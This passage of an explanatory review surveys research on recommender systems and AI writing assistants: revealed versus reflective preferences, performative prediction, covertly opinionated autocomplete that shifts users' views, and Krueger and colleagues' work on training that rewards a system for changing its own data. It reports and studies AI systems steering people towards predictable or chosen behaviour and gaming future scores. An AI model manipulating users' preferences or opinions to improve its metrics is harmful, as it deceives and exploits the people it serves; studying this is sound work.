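Kleinberg and colleagues make two assumptions in their model. The first is that users correctly estimate what a visit is worth to them. People who underestimate how long they will stay could keep coming back even though their visits leave them worse off, and the platform would not get the warning of a sudden departure. The second is that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences, so the model's results can't show that this view is correct.

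### What Twitter users said about their timelines

If revealed preference held on social media, people should prefer the posts that an engagement-based ranking picks for them. Milli and colleagues tested this in February 2023 with 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking picked for each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

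The recent tweets served as a baseline because they reflect whom people choose to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will get angry tweets in either timeline, so any extra anger in the ranked timeline comes from the ranking.

Overall, participants rated the tweets from Twitter's ranking slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the answers typically vary). But they rated the political tweets it picked 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and the ranking's tweets generally made people feel worse about their political opponents.

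Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking than with a chronological timeline. Yet for political tweets, the ranking showed people posts they wanted less than those in the chronological timeline.

A gap of 0.18 standard deviations is small, and it comes from a single snapshot of each person's timeline. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Still, the theory of revealed preference predicts no gap in this direction. The overall result is some evidence against the critics of engagement, because it suggests that outside politics, Twitter's ranking gave people somewhat more of what they said they wanted.

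### Actual and ideal preferences

Milli and colleagues asked people what they thought of an existing ranking. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders to compare the effects of serving different preferences.

The researchers first asked 898 people about 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article, people rated how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained one set of models to predict the "actual" ratings of ten of these articles and another set to predict the "ideal" ratings. Both sets based their predictions on how likely the person was to read each of the other 42 articles now or save it for later.

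In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts. Each was then recommended either the article one model predicted they would actually most want to read, the article another model predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random article. The two models picked the same article for many people, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 participants for whom they differed. For example, the ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

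| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1 to 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay for the service per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People were more likely to choose the articles they actually wanted, and enjoyed them more, but they felt better off after reading the ones they ideally wanted. They were also slightly more inclined to return to the service that recommended what they ideally wanted, and to pay for it. A company that looked only at clicks would keep the model that predicts what people actually want, but it might decide differently if it looked at the other results too.

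The experiment probably overstates how much would change on an ordinary news site. Khambatta and colleagues chose the ten articles partly because they produced large gaps between actual and ideal ratings. The "actual" model also learned from what people said they wanted to read, not from what they clicked. People reported feeling better off immediately after reading, but nobody checked whether the finance tips improved their finances. Those who want to be people who read about pensions may also be inclined to say that the reading was worthwhile.

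In practice, people can also turn down ideal recommendations, as 60% of those offered one did in the study by Khambatta and colleagues. The researchers made all participants read the recommended article anyway, so that they could compare the articles fairly, and the benefits of the ideal ones did not depend significantly on whether people had chosen to read them. But on a real site, the people who turned down the ideal recommendation would have read something else, or nothing.

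### Good suggestions that people ignore

One of the three researchers behind *Recommendation and Temptation* subscribed to Netflix when it still sent DVDs by post, and first ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long. They returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight when they had little else to do.

Anwar and colleagues conclude that a system can't simply recommend whatever is best for people, because they may not take it. In their model, every option has an enrichment value, which is what the person gains from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. Both differ from person to person. The person takes the option with the highest choice score:

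choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the person gives to enrichment when choosing. Suppose the woman's λ is 0.25 when she comes home tired, and she can choose from three dinners.

| Dinner | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup from the freezer | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Cheap curry from round the corner | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
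| Usual burger | 2 | 8 | 6.50 |

If she is about to order the burger, reminding her about the soup won't change her choice, because the burger still has the higher score. Suggesting the curry, which scores slightly higher than the burger, raises her enrichment from 2 to 6. But if she is about to heat the soup, the same suggestion leads her to choose the curry instead and lowers her enrichment from 9 to 6, so the assistant should stay silent.

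The assistant may not know which kind of evening it is. If b is the probability that she is heading for the burger, staying silent gives an expected enrichment of 2b + 9(1 − b), or 9 − 7b, while suggesting the curry gives 6. Suggesting the curry is therefore better only if b is above 3/7, or about 43%. Anwar and colleagues prove that repeating this kind of calculation at each step is the best strategy in their model if the assistant knows everything except which alternative the person currently has.

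No real system has that much information, so they also tested a version that estimates the values from choices and ratings. It assumes that people give more weight to enrichment when rating something than when choosing it. In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, this version produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, by ratings, by temptation or by enrichment alone. Ranking by clicks did better than ranking by enrichment when the users' alternatives were poor, because it kept users away from those worse alternatives.

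The artificial users followed the model of how people behave, so the simulations show that the method works if that model is right. Another test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate the choices and assume that temptation did not affect the ratings.

An alternative can also be better because it is closer. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes someone who sits in traffic to reach a highly rated restaurant across town, then wishes they had gone to a nearby café. The restaurant's rating doesn't account for the journey. Uğurel and Yabe propose that software recommend an outing only if the enjoyment is likely enough to outweigh the trouble of getting there, or if the person is unlikely to regret missing a better option. Otherwise it could suggest something safer or let the person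 choose. They too tested their rules on simulated people.

### Job seekers and the size of the gap

Choices can be a poor guide to benefit even when temptation plays no part. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, studied recommendations of vacancies with France's public employment service. They point out that an application shows only that a job seemed worth applying for. It doesn't show how much the person stands to gain, which also depends on their chance of getting the job. In their model, the value of showing someone a vacancy is proportional to:

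P(hired if they apply) × [−ln(1 − P(they apply))]

The part in square brackets grows faster than the chance that the person applies, because people are most likely to apply for the jobs that would benefit them most. Suppose a job seeker has a 40% chance of applying for one job and a 2% chance of getting it if they apply. For a second job, they have a 20% chance of applying and a 6% chance of getting it if they apply. The first job's value is 0.02 × 0.51 = 0.010, and the second's is 0.06 × 0.22 = 0.013. A system trained to predict applications would rank the first job higher, although the second is worth about 30% more to the person.

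The chances of 2% and 6% are realistic, as they are the median chances of success for the vacancies that came top in two existing rankings, one based on job seekers' stated criteria and one trained to predict hires. The rankings barely overlapped, and on average the vacancy most likely to lead to a hire came 2,027th in the ranking by stated criteria.

Bied and colleagues then ran two field experiments, with 18,947 job seekers in 2022 and 30,973 in 2023. Each participant received a list of vacancies from a randomly assigned algorithm. In the first experiment, people responded better to lists that combined stated criteria with hiring predictions than to lists based on either alone. The second experiment added an algorithm trained on applications and another that combined preferences, applications and hires.

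According to the model, the combined algorithm came very close to the best possible ranking. The algorithm trained on applications did only slightly worse, and both were far better than the two original rankings. Predicted behaviour and benefit did therefore diverge, but Bied and colleagues call the gap "quantitatively modest".

Job applications are probably the best case for revealed preference, because people think before they apply and applying takes effort. But Bied and colleagues estimated the benefit partly from behaviour, using their model and data on applications and hires. They did not ask people a year later whether they liked their jobs. If job seekers are wrong about which jobs they would enjoy, the estimate will contain the same error.

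### The charge of paternalism

Any system that follows people's ideals instead of their behaviour can be accused of paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Stated preferences can be aspirational. The researcher who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* presumably meant to watch it, but didn't open the case for four months. That delay was better evidence than the order of what the researcher wanted from an evening at home. A service that trusted such intentions would have kept sending long historical epics that went unwatched.

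Enjoyment matters too. Participants in Khambatta and colleagues' study enjoyed the ideal articles less, by half a point on a seven-point scale. A developer who decides that this loss was good for them is settling, on their behalf, a conflict between what they enjoy and what they say they want in surveys, and it isn't obvious that the survey answers should always take priority.

People don't always reflect much before answering surveys, either. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The new timelines were less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Some people may want this after careful thought, but others may have answered "yes" to whatever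 they agreed with, and a developer can learn little about their considered interests from such answers.

Predictions of people's ideals can also be wrong. When Khambatta and colleagues checked their models, the article with the highest predicted rating was among the person's own top three out of ten at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for random guessing. If an assistant cancelled the woman's burger because of such a prediction, it might well replace it with something she didn't want on reflection either.

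Khambatta and colleagues argue that their approach serves each person's own ideals. Policies that nudge people towards better choices usually require an official or a designer to decide what is better for everyone. A personalised model can instead recommend finance tips to one reader and celebrity gossip to another, if that is what each would ideally want. This is a good answer to the complaint that developers impose their own values, but a weaker one when the model gets a person's ideals wrong.

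Another reply is that no ranking is neutral, because something has to come first. A developer who ranks by clicks has also taken a side, usually that of the user's impulsive self. In the party example, the host can keep serving chips, but Kleinberg and colleagues recommend finding out which foods guests regret eating before using empty bowls as a guide to what they want.

It also matters how the system uses its prediction. Sixty per cent of the people who received an ideal recommendation declined it, so the recommender did not override anyone, whereas an assistant that silently cancelled a burger order would. Some cases in between are more troubling than they look. Anwar and colleagues imagine a student who opens a video site to avoid revising for an exam. Their algorithm might suggest a worthy but unexciting video about language models, so that the student gives up and goes back to work.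 A student who had asked for help with procrastination might be grateful, but one who hadn't would leave without knowing that it was because the site had deliberately bored them.

Behaviour is the most reliable guide to what people want when they know their options, have time to think and have lived with the results of similar choices before. Job applications come close to meeting these conditions. The ranking based only on what job seekers said they were looking for favoured jobs they were unlikely to get, which is partly why it did much worse than the one that learned from their applications. In such cases, a system that gave more weight to people's words than to their actions would probably serve them badly.

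Reflective preferences explain other cases better, such as feeds that have no natural end, or political posts that keep people reading and make them angry. They also explain why people act against their own habits. Suppose the woman orders burgers on most late evenings, but moves money into a savings account every payday and has twice deleted the delivery app. These are choices too, and someone who relied on revealed preference alone would have to explain why she keeps making sacrifices to stop herself from getting what she prefers. The two-selves model explains this easily, without relying on a survey.

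An assistant that noticed this pattern could ask her about it. If she tells it not to suggest burgers on weekdays, complying isn't paternalistic, even on a Tuesday when she would have accepted one. It would be harder to defend an assistant that inferred the same rule from her bank transfers and applied it without telling her.

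## How suggestions change the choices they predict

When the assistant predicts that the woman will want a burger and sends her a notification about one, it also makes her more likely to order it, because she is tired and the notification doesn't mention the soup in her freezer. If she orders the burger, the log records a correct prediction, but not what she would have eaten without the notification.

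This can happen even if the developers scored the assistant only on accuracy and nobody wanted it to change her habits.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, and the applicant defaults. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce the effect it is named after, in which publishing or acting on a forecast changes the outcome.

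Developers usually assume that their data come from a fixed distribution, meaning a stable pattern of how often each outcome occurs in each situation. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model in use. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's error then has to be measured on the behaviour that follows from using it:

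PR(θ) = E [ ℓ(Z; θ) ], where Z comes from D(θ)

Z is one observed case, such as a late evening and what the woman ordered. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the forecast was, E is the average over cases, and PR is the performative risk. Because θ affects both the forecast and the behaviour, a model can lower its risk either by fitting what people do or by changing it.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model.

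The two can differ, as a version of the paper's coin-flipping example shows. Suppose the woman would order a burger on 70% of late evenings if the assistant's forecast were a neutral 50%. The higher the forecast, the more prominently the assistant shows the burger, and each percentage point above 50 adds 0.2 points to the chance that she orders it:

chance of a burger = 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5)

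The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a burger and 0 for anything else.

| Forecast | How often she orders a burger | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
| 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.1833 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.2000 |

Developers who start with a forecast of 70% find that she orders burgers on 74% of evenings. They retrain the model to forecast 74%, observe 74.8%, and soon arrive at 75%, where the forecast matches her behaviour and retraining changes nothing. The optimal forecast overstates how often she orders burgers by almost seven points, but it has a lower average loss than the 75% forecast because it makes her habits more one-sided and therefore easier to predict.

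Anyone who checked the stable model against the log would find it perfectly calibrated, although five of the 75 points are due to the assistant. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data and still make forecasts that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Roughly, no efficient test of the forecasts against the outcomes would expose these predictors. To detect the assistant's five-point effect, an auditor would have to compare the woman's orders with what she orders when the assistant makes no suggestions.

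In this example, the stable model is nearly as accurate as the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are close together whenever certain conditions hold, including that a small change in the model changes behaviour only slightly. Without such conditions, retraining may never reach a stable model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example where people react more strongly and methods that look for a stable model arrive at the model with the highest performative risk.

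The framework also assumes that a given model always produces the same behaviour, whenever the developers deploy it. It therefore describes how a notification sways tonight's order towards the burger better than how a taste for burgers grows over the winter.

### Performative power

How much influence a company has depends on how strongly people react to what it does. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this:

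P = the maximum, over all changes f that the firm could make, of the average of E [ dist(z(u), z_f(u)) ] over its users

Here z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the firm made change f, and "dist" is whatever measure of difference the investigator chooses. (Strictly, P is a supremum, which also covers cases where the firm can approach a maximum without reaching it.)

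For example, suppose a food delivery app could change its ranking so that half its users order two more burgers a month and the other half order two fewer. Total sales would stay the same, but each user's behaviour would change by two burgers a month, so the app's performative power would be at least 2. It could be higher, because another change might have a larger effect.

Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning from steering. A firm with little performative power can't do much better than fit its model to existing data, while one with a lot can also gain by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. In the burger example, if the woman ignored the assistant completely, the stable and optimal forecasts would both be 70%.

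In their theoretical models, a monopoly has the most power when it can personalise its decisions, while competition and outside options reduce that power. In one model, two firms that offer perfect substitutes have no power. That result probably doesn't apply to an assistant that has two years of a user's receipts and notes on her allergies, because a rival without this information isn't a perfect substitute.

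Investigators can estimate a platform's minimum performative power without access to the company's internal workings. Hardt and colleagues prove that if a platform could swap the first two items on a page, its performative power is at least the swap's effect on clicks, provided that what one person sees doesn't affect what others do. They apply this to an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advert from second position to first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase from about 0.023.

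This measures how much suggestions influence users, not whether that influence harms them. Traffic forecasts also change the traffic they predict, and drivers may well be grateful for a forecast that sends some of them down an emptier road.

### Ratings and text that follow the prediction

Some of the earliest experimental evidence comes from film ratings. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues asked MovieLens users to re-rate films. The site showed predicted ratings next to some of the films, and the researchers had made some of these predictions a star too high or too low. Users' new ratings tended to move towards the false predictions.

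*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) reports laboratory experiments in which people's ratings of television programmes shifted towards the ratings a system had shown them, even though they rated each programme immediately after watching it. The effect depended on how reliable they thought the system was, so they weren't just repeating the last number they had seen.

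Such ratings make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would give a film three stars on her own, but gives it 3.4 after seeing the site predict four. The measured error is 0.6 stars instead of 1, and developers who retrain on her rating will overestimate how much she likes such films. The experiments don't show whether people enjoyed the films more or only reported higher numbers, but the error in the data is the same either way.

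Phone keyboards have a similar effect on writing. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked 109 people to caption 12 pictures each. The keyboard always suggested three words for four of the pictures, suggested none for another four, and suggested words for the other four only when the software was confident.

The researchers counted a word as predictable if the software would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter. They also applied this test to captions written without suggestions, so they could compare the texts themselves and not just how often people tapped a suggestion. With suggestions, people wrote shorter captions with fewer unpredictable words. For example, they tended to call a baseball player a "man" instead of a "hitter". They also typed faster, although fast typists gained less speed.

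A company that measured only how often its keyboard guessed the next word correctly would count some of this as an improvement. But shorter captions aren't necessarily worse, and the test keyboard made editing unusually awkward, which may have encouraged people to write more simply.

Language models suggest whole phrases, which can carry more of a writer's meaning than single words do. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States wrote either alone or with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. With suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans, and described their own food and festivals more as a Western visitor might. The suggestions also increased the Americans' productivity more. A model predicts the next phrase from the writing it learned from,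 and the phrases it suggested to the Indian participants were often ones that other people would be more likely to write.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People who adopt an assistant's phrases may also adopt its opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

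People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Survey answers shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction.

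Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5% in full from the assistant, so they were not just accepting text to finish quickly. Even those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences showed a clear effect in their writing. Only 10% of participants recognised that the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant agreed with them, compared with 30% when it argued against their view.

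Jakesch and colleagues had no reliable measure of what participants thought before they started. Two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants, dealt with this and other weaknesses. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without it. On a five-point scale, the views of people who used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than the views of people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions, though these people may have differed from the others to begin with.

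In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, and the control group did not. Telling people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

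AI text can also influence people who are only reading. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,004 participants. Those who saw an AI-written summary on a mock page of search results took positions closer to the summary's than those who saw none, and their intentions and support for policies moved in the same direction. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, much as the top advert got more clicks.

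These experiments show that suggestions can change opinions, at least for a short time, but they probably overstate an ordinary assistant's effect. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which studies moment by moment how people take up such suggestions, describes an opinionated assistant as an "analytic extreme" that makes the process easier to observe. An assistant that predicted its user well would usually suggest what the user was already going to argue. When a participant in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment argued strongly for one side, GPT-3 tended to continue in the same direction, so the researchers had to insert another hidden instruction to keep it on the opposite side. A personalised assistant may therefore be more likely to confirm someone's opinions than to reverse them, though none of these experiments tested that.

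### Recommenders that train on their own influence

In all these experiments, the software stayed the same while people reacted to it, but real recommenders also retrain on those reactions. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated the effects of this retraining in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Algorithmic confounding means that the data reflect both what people like and what the system showed them.

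In the simulation, each item has a fixed value to each user. The user knows most of that value in advance and discovers the rest by trying the item. Users choose the item with the highest score:

score = known value × rank^(−0.8)

The second factor represents the tendency to pick items near the top of a list. It is 1 for the first item, 0.57 for the second and 0.16 for the tenth. Suppose a delivery app lists a burger first and ramen second, and the woman knows they are worth 0.5 and 0.8 to her. The burger scores 0.5 and the ramen about 0.46, so she orders the burger. An app that treats her order as a sign of her taste may then move the ramen further down, where she would choose it only if it were even better.

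Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at each step, and averaged the results over ten runs. They compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one based on every item's true value to each user. In some simulations they trained the systems once, and in others they retrained them at every step on all the data so far.

Users' behaviour became more alike, and more so with repeated retraining, but they did not get more value from their choices. The users who got relatively little value were those whose behaviour had become most like other people's, which suggests that the recommenders led them to worse choices. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a software tool for such simulations, emphasises that behaviour became more uniform than it would have if everyone had received the recommendations that suited them best, so shared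 tastes alone cannot explain the similarity.

People's preferences never change in this simulation, so the narrowing comes entirely from what the system shows them and what it learns from their choices. Developers usually test a new recommender on old logs, which may not reveal the narrowing. Chaney and colleagues point out that these tests favour systems that resemble the one that shaped the logs.

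The simulation is limited because each user can choose an item only once, which rules out repeat visits to the same burger bar. The researchers also assumed the strength of the ranking effect, although they based it on observed clicks and got similar results with other values.

Field evidence supports only part of the result. Holtz and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, ran an experiment on Spotify in which some users received personalised podcast recommendations and others received podcasts popular with their demographic group. Personalisation increased podcast listening by about 29%. As in the simulation, it reduced the variety in each person's listening, by about 12%. But it increased variety across all users by about 6%, so they became less alike, whereas users in the simulation became more alike.

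### Agents that choose for people

In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) measured the distinctiveness of people's choices (how unpopular they are with everyone else) and their diversity (how varied one person's choices are). Columbia Business School has promoted the research as suggesting that using AI makes people's choices more alike, but the paper's result is more complicated.

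Their first study used old Facebook data from 1,000 Americans. For each person, GPT-4o made 50 choices between two pages the person followed, first as a generic agent with no information about them and then as a personalised agent given their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a short description based on their posts. Compared with random picks from the same pairs, both agents favoured popular pages, but the effect was more than 2.5 times as large for the generic agent. The personalised agent, however, reduced the variety of topics more.

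In the second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, books and podcasts. The two agents chose the same number of items from the same catalogues. The personalised agent had a summary of the person's ChatGPT history. The researchers measured variety by topic and by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar items. The table shows how the agents' choices differed from the person's own, in standard deviations.

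| Measure | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of topics | +0.29 | No significant difference |
| Average distance between the items' embeddings | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent chose much more popular items than people did, which supports the school's claim. The personalised agent chose less popular ones, so on this measure it made people less alike, but it also reduced one kind of variety within each person's choices. This resembles the Spotify result, although the software and measures were different.

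In two further tests, agents narrowed choices more when they picked items one at a time than when they picked the whole set at once, and more when they used a person's past choices of the same kind than when they used a general description. A dinner assistant that suggests one meal each evening based on earlier orders does both. If it planned a week of dinners together, it could at least detect repeats, such as five burgers.

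In this research, agents made choices in people's place and nobody had to live with the results, so it can't show that people's own tastes became narrower. Matz and colleagues had also randomly assigned participants to see the catalogues either in random order or as sorted by ChatGPT, with or without personalisation. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied people's choices were.

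That looks hard to reconcile with the search adverts and with Chaney and colleagues' assumption about ranking. But these participants had to pick at least ten items, could see all 150, and could change their minds before submitting. Someone who clicks one search result, or accepts the single dinner on her phone, looks at far fewer alternatives. A suggestion's effect may depend less on its position than on whether the person then considers other options.

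### How to tell narrowing from learning

All advice influences people. A friend who recommends a restaurant hopes to change where you eat. This influence can be good for people, as it was for the player who learned about mutexes from PEARL, the puzzle assistant. Recommendations can also widen people's tastes by introducing them to music they would never have searched for. Even narrower habits can be a sign of learning, as when someone tries ten cuisines and then mostly eats the two she likes best.

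Less variety alone doesn't show harm, because the value people get from their choices also matters. If a suggestion helps someone discover that an item is better than she thought, her choices may narrow while their value to her rises. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, choices narrowed without that gain. The researchers could tell because they had set the value of every item themselves. Spotify's podcast counts and the keyboard researchers' word counts don't show whether listeners or writers were better off.

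The experiment on standardised testing comes closer, because one group read the assistant's arguments as a list. If people had changed their minds only because they learned new arguments, the list should have changed opinions about as much as the assistant did. It changed them less, so some of the shift probably came from writing alongside the suggestions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may have inferred their opinions from what they had just written, or adjusted their opinions to match it, but that the experiments could not identify the cause. People may also have read a suggestion in the middle of their own sentence more carefully than a list.

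To study the dinner assistant in the same way, researchers could randomly choose some users to receive no suggestions over the winter, then switch suggestions off for everyone in spring and show them all the full menu. Suppose the woman received burger suggestions all winter. If she then goes back to soup, the notifications influenced individual orders without changing her tastes much. If she keeps ordering burgers after trying the ramen and the curry again, she has probably learned that she prefers them. But if she keeps ordering burgers and hasn't tried anything else since November, neither she nor the assistant has much evidence that she likes them best.

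## Whether training rewards a system for making people predictable

Burger notifications all winter could narrow the woman's habits even if nothing in the assistant's training favoured that result. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a stronger claim about the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which companies typically design to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. According to Russell, the way to maximise it is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to show people what they already like. The company can then show users items they are likely to click on, which brings in more revenue.

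Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so an algorithm can gain by making its users more extreme. He says the consequences include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO. His later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* presents social media algorithms as perhaps the clearest example of why people should shape technology and not let it shape them.

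Arithmetic alone shows that predictable users can raise a system's score. It is harder to show that training would teach a system to make people predictable, and harder still to show that this has already happened on real platforms.

### How narrower tastes improve a forecast

Imagine that a delivery app offers four dishes and the woman is equally likely to order any of them. Even the best possible forecast of tonight's order is right only 25% of the time. Entropy measures how unpredictable she is:

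H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that she orders dish i, and ln is the natural logarithm, so H is measured in units called nats. With four equally likely dishes, H is 1.39 nats. It would be zero if she always ordered the same dish.

By spring, she orders the burger 85% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time, so a forecast of "burger" is now right 85% of the time. The entropy of her orders has fallen to 0.59 nats. The forecaster had the exact probabilities in both seasons, so its forecasts improved only because her ordering changed.

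The app's accuracy could also have risen from 25% to 85% because the model learned her existing habits. If she had always eaten burgers after late meetings and curry on Fridays, the model could have found this pattern and predicted her orders better without changing her diet. Developers who look only at accuracy can't tell whether the app learned her habits or changed them.

Russell's claim is about clicks, and in a simple case the app's click rate equals its accuracy. If the app can show her only one dish, and she clicks only when it is the dish she wants, the app gets a click 25% of the time in autumn and 85% in spring. The company would profit from the change in her, but training wouldn't necessarily teach the app to cause it.

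### Incentives that training hides or reveals

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when training starts to exploit changes that a system causes in its own data. They call such a change auto-induced distributional shift, an idea that overlaps with performative prediction. The shift isn't always bad. For example, a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions makes collisions rarer, as intended.

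The researchers used four terms to describe a system's incentives. The examples in the table apply them to the dinner assistant.

| Incentive | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The behaviour would raise the score | Narrower habits would make the forecasts more accurate |
| Hidden | Training would not teach the behaviour more often than chance | Training corrects each forecast using only that evening's order |
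| Revealed | Training would teach the behaviour, given enough capacity and experience | Developers repeatedly copy whichever version was most accurate over the past month |
| Pursued | The system actually does it | The surviving version makes suggestions that narrow her habits |

Developers already routinely hide one incentive from a model by holding back a test set, which is data for checking the finished model. The model would score higher if it memorised the test answers, but training never gives it access to them. Even an incentive that training does reveal may have no effect, for example because the system has too little data or can raise its score more easily in another way.

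Developers may accidentally reveal a hidden incentive by changing the training method, even if they leave the score unchanged. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with population-based training, which trains many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%.

In their supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both centred on zero. The score is the squared error, so the best guess for each number is zero. However, if the learner guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. If a number has a variance of 1, the expected error of a guess g is:

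expected squared error = 1 + g²

A guess of 0.5 therefore adds 0.25 to the error at the current step. If the other number also normally has a variance of 1, the guess removes an error of 1 at the next step.

| Strategy | Error on the number it guesses badly | Error on the other number | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess zero for both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Keep guessing just above 0.5 for one | About 1.25 | 0 | About 1.25 |

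Ordinary training passed the test. It adjusts each guess to reduce the current error, so the guesses move towards zero and the learner never gets the lower error that higher guesses would bring later. Population-based training often failed when the population was large and the intervals were short. It compares learners by their error at the end of each interval. By then, a learner that has been guessing above 0.5 has an easier task, so the method copies it. A dinner assistant that behaved like this learner would make a slightly worse suggestion tonight because that would make tomorrow's order easier to forecast.

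Another test used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect rewards. At each step, an agent could cooperate or defect. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately but earned it a full point at the next step. The researchers set the training method to count only immediate rewards, so the agent should have learned to defect. But with population-based training, it often learned to cooperate.

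This also happened without a population, in 10 of 30 runs of a common method called Q-learning, but only under specially chosen starting conditions. An agent that was cooperating had usually cooperated on the previous step too, so the method credited the current action with a reward that the previous action had earned. A system that is set to ignore the future can therefore still act as if the future mattered.

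### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrived, the recommender put one type of article at the top, and the reader clicked on an article. By design, readers became more interested in whichever type was at the top. Types of reader who liked the top article also became more likely to use the service, relative to those who didn't.

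The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, and every learner began with its own copy of the same readership. They compared ordinary training with a version that copied the most accurate learners every ten steps.

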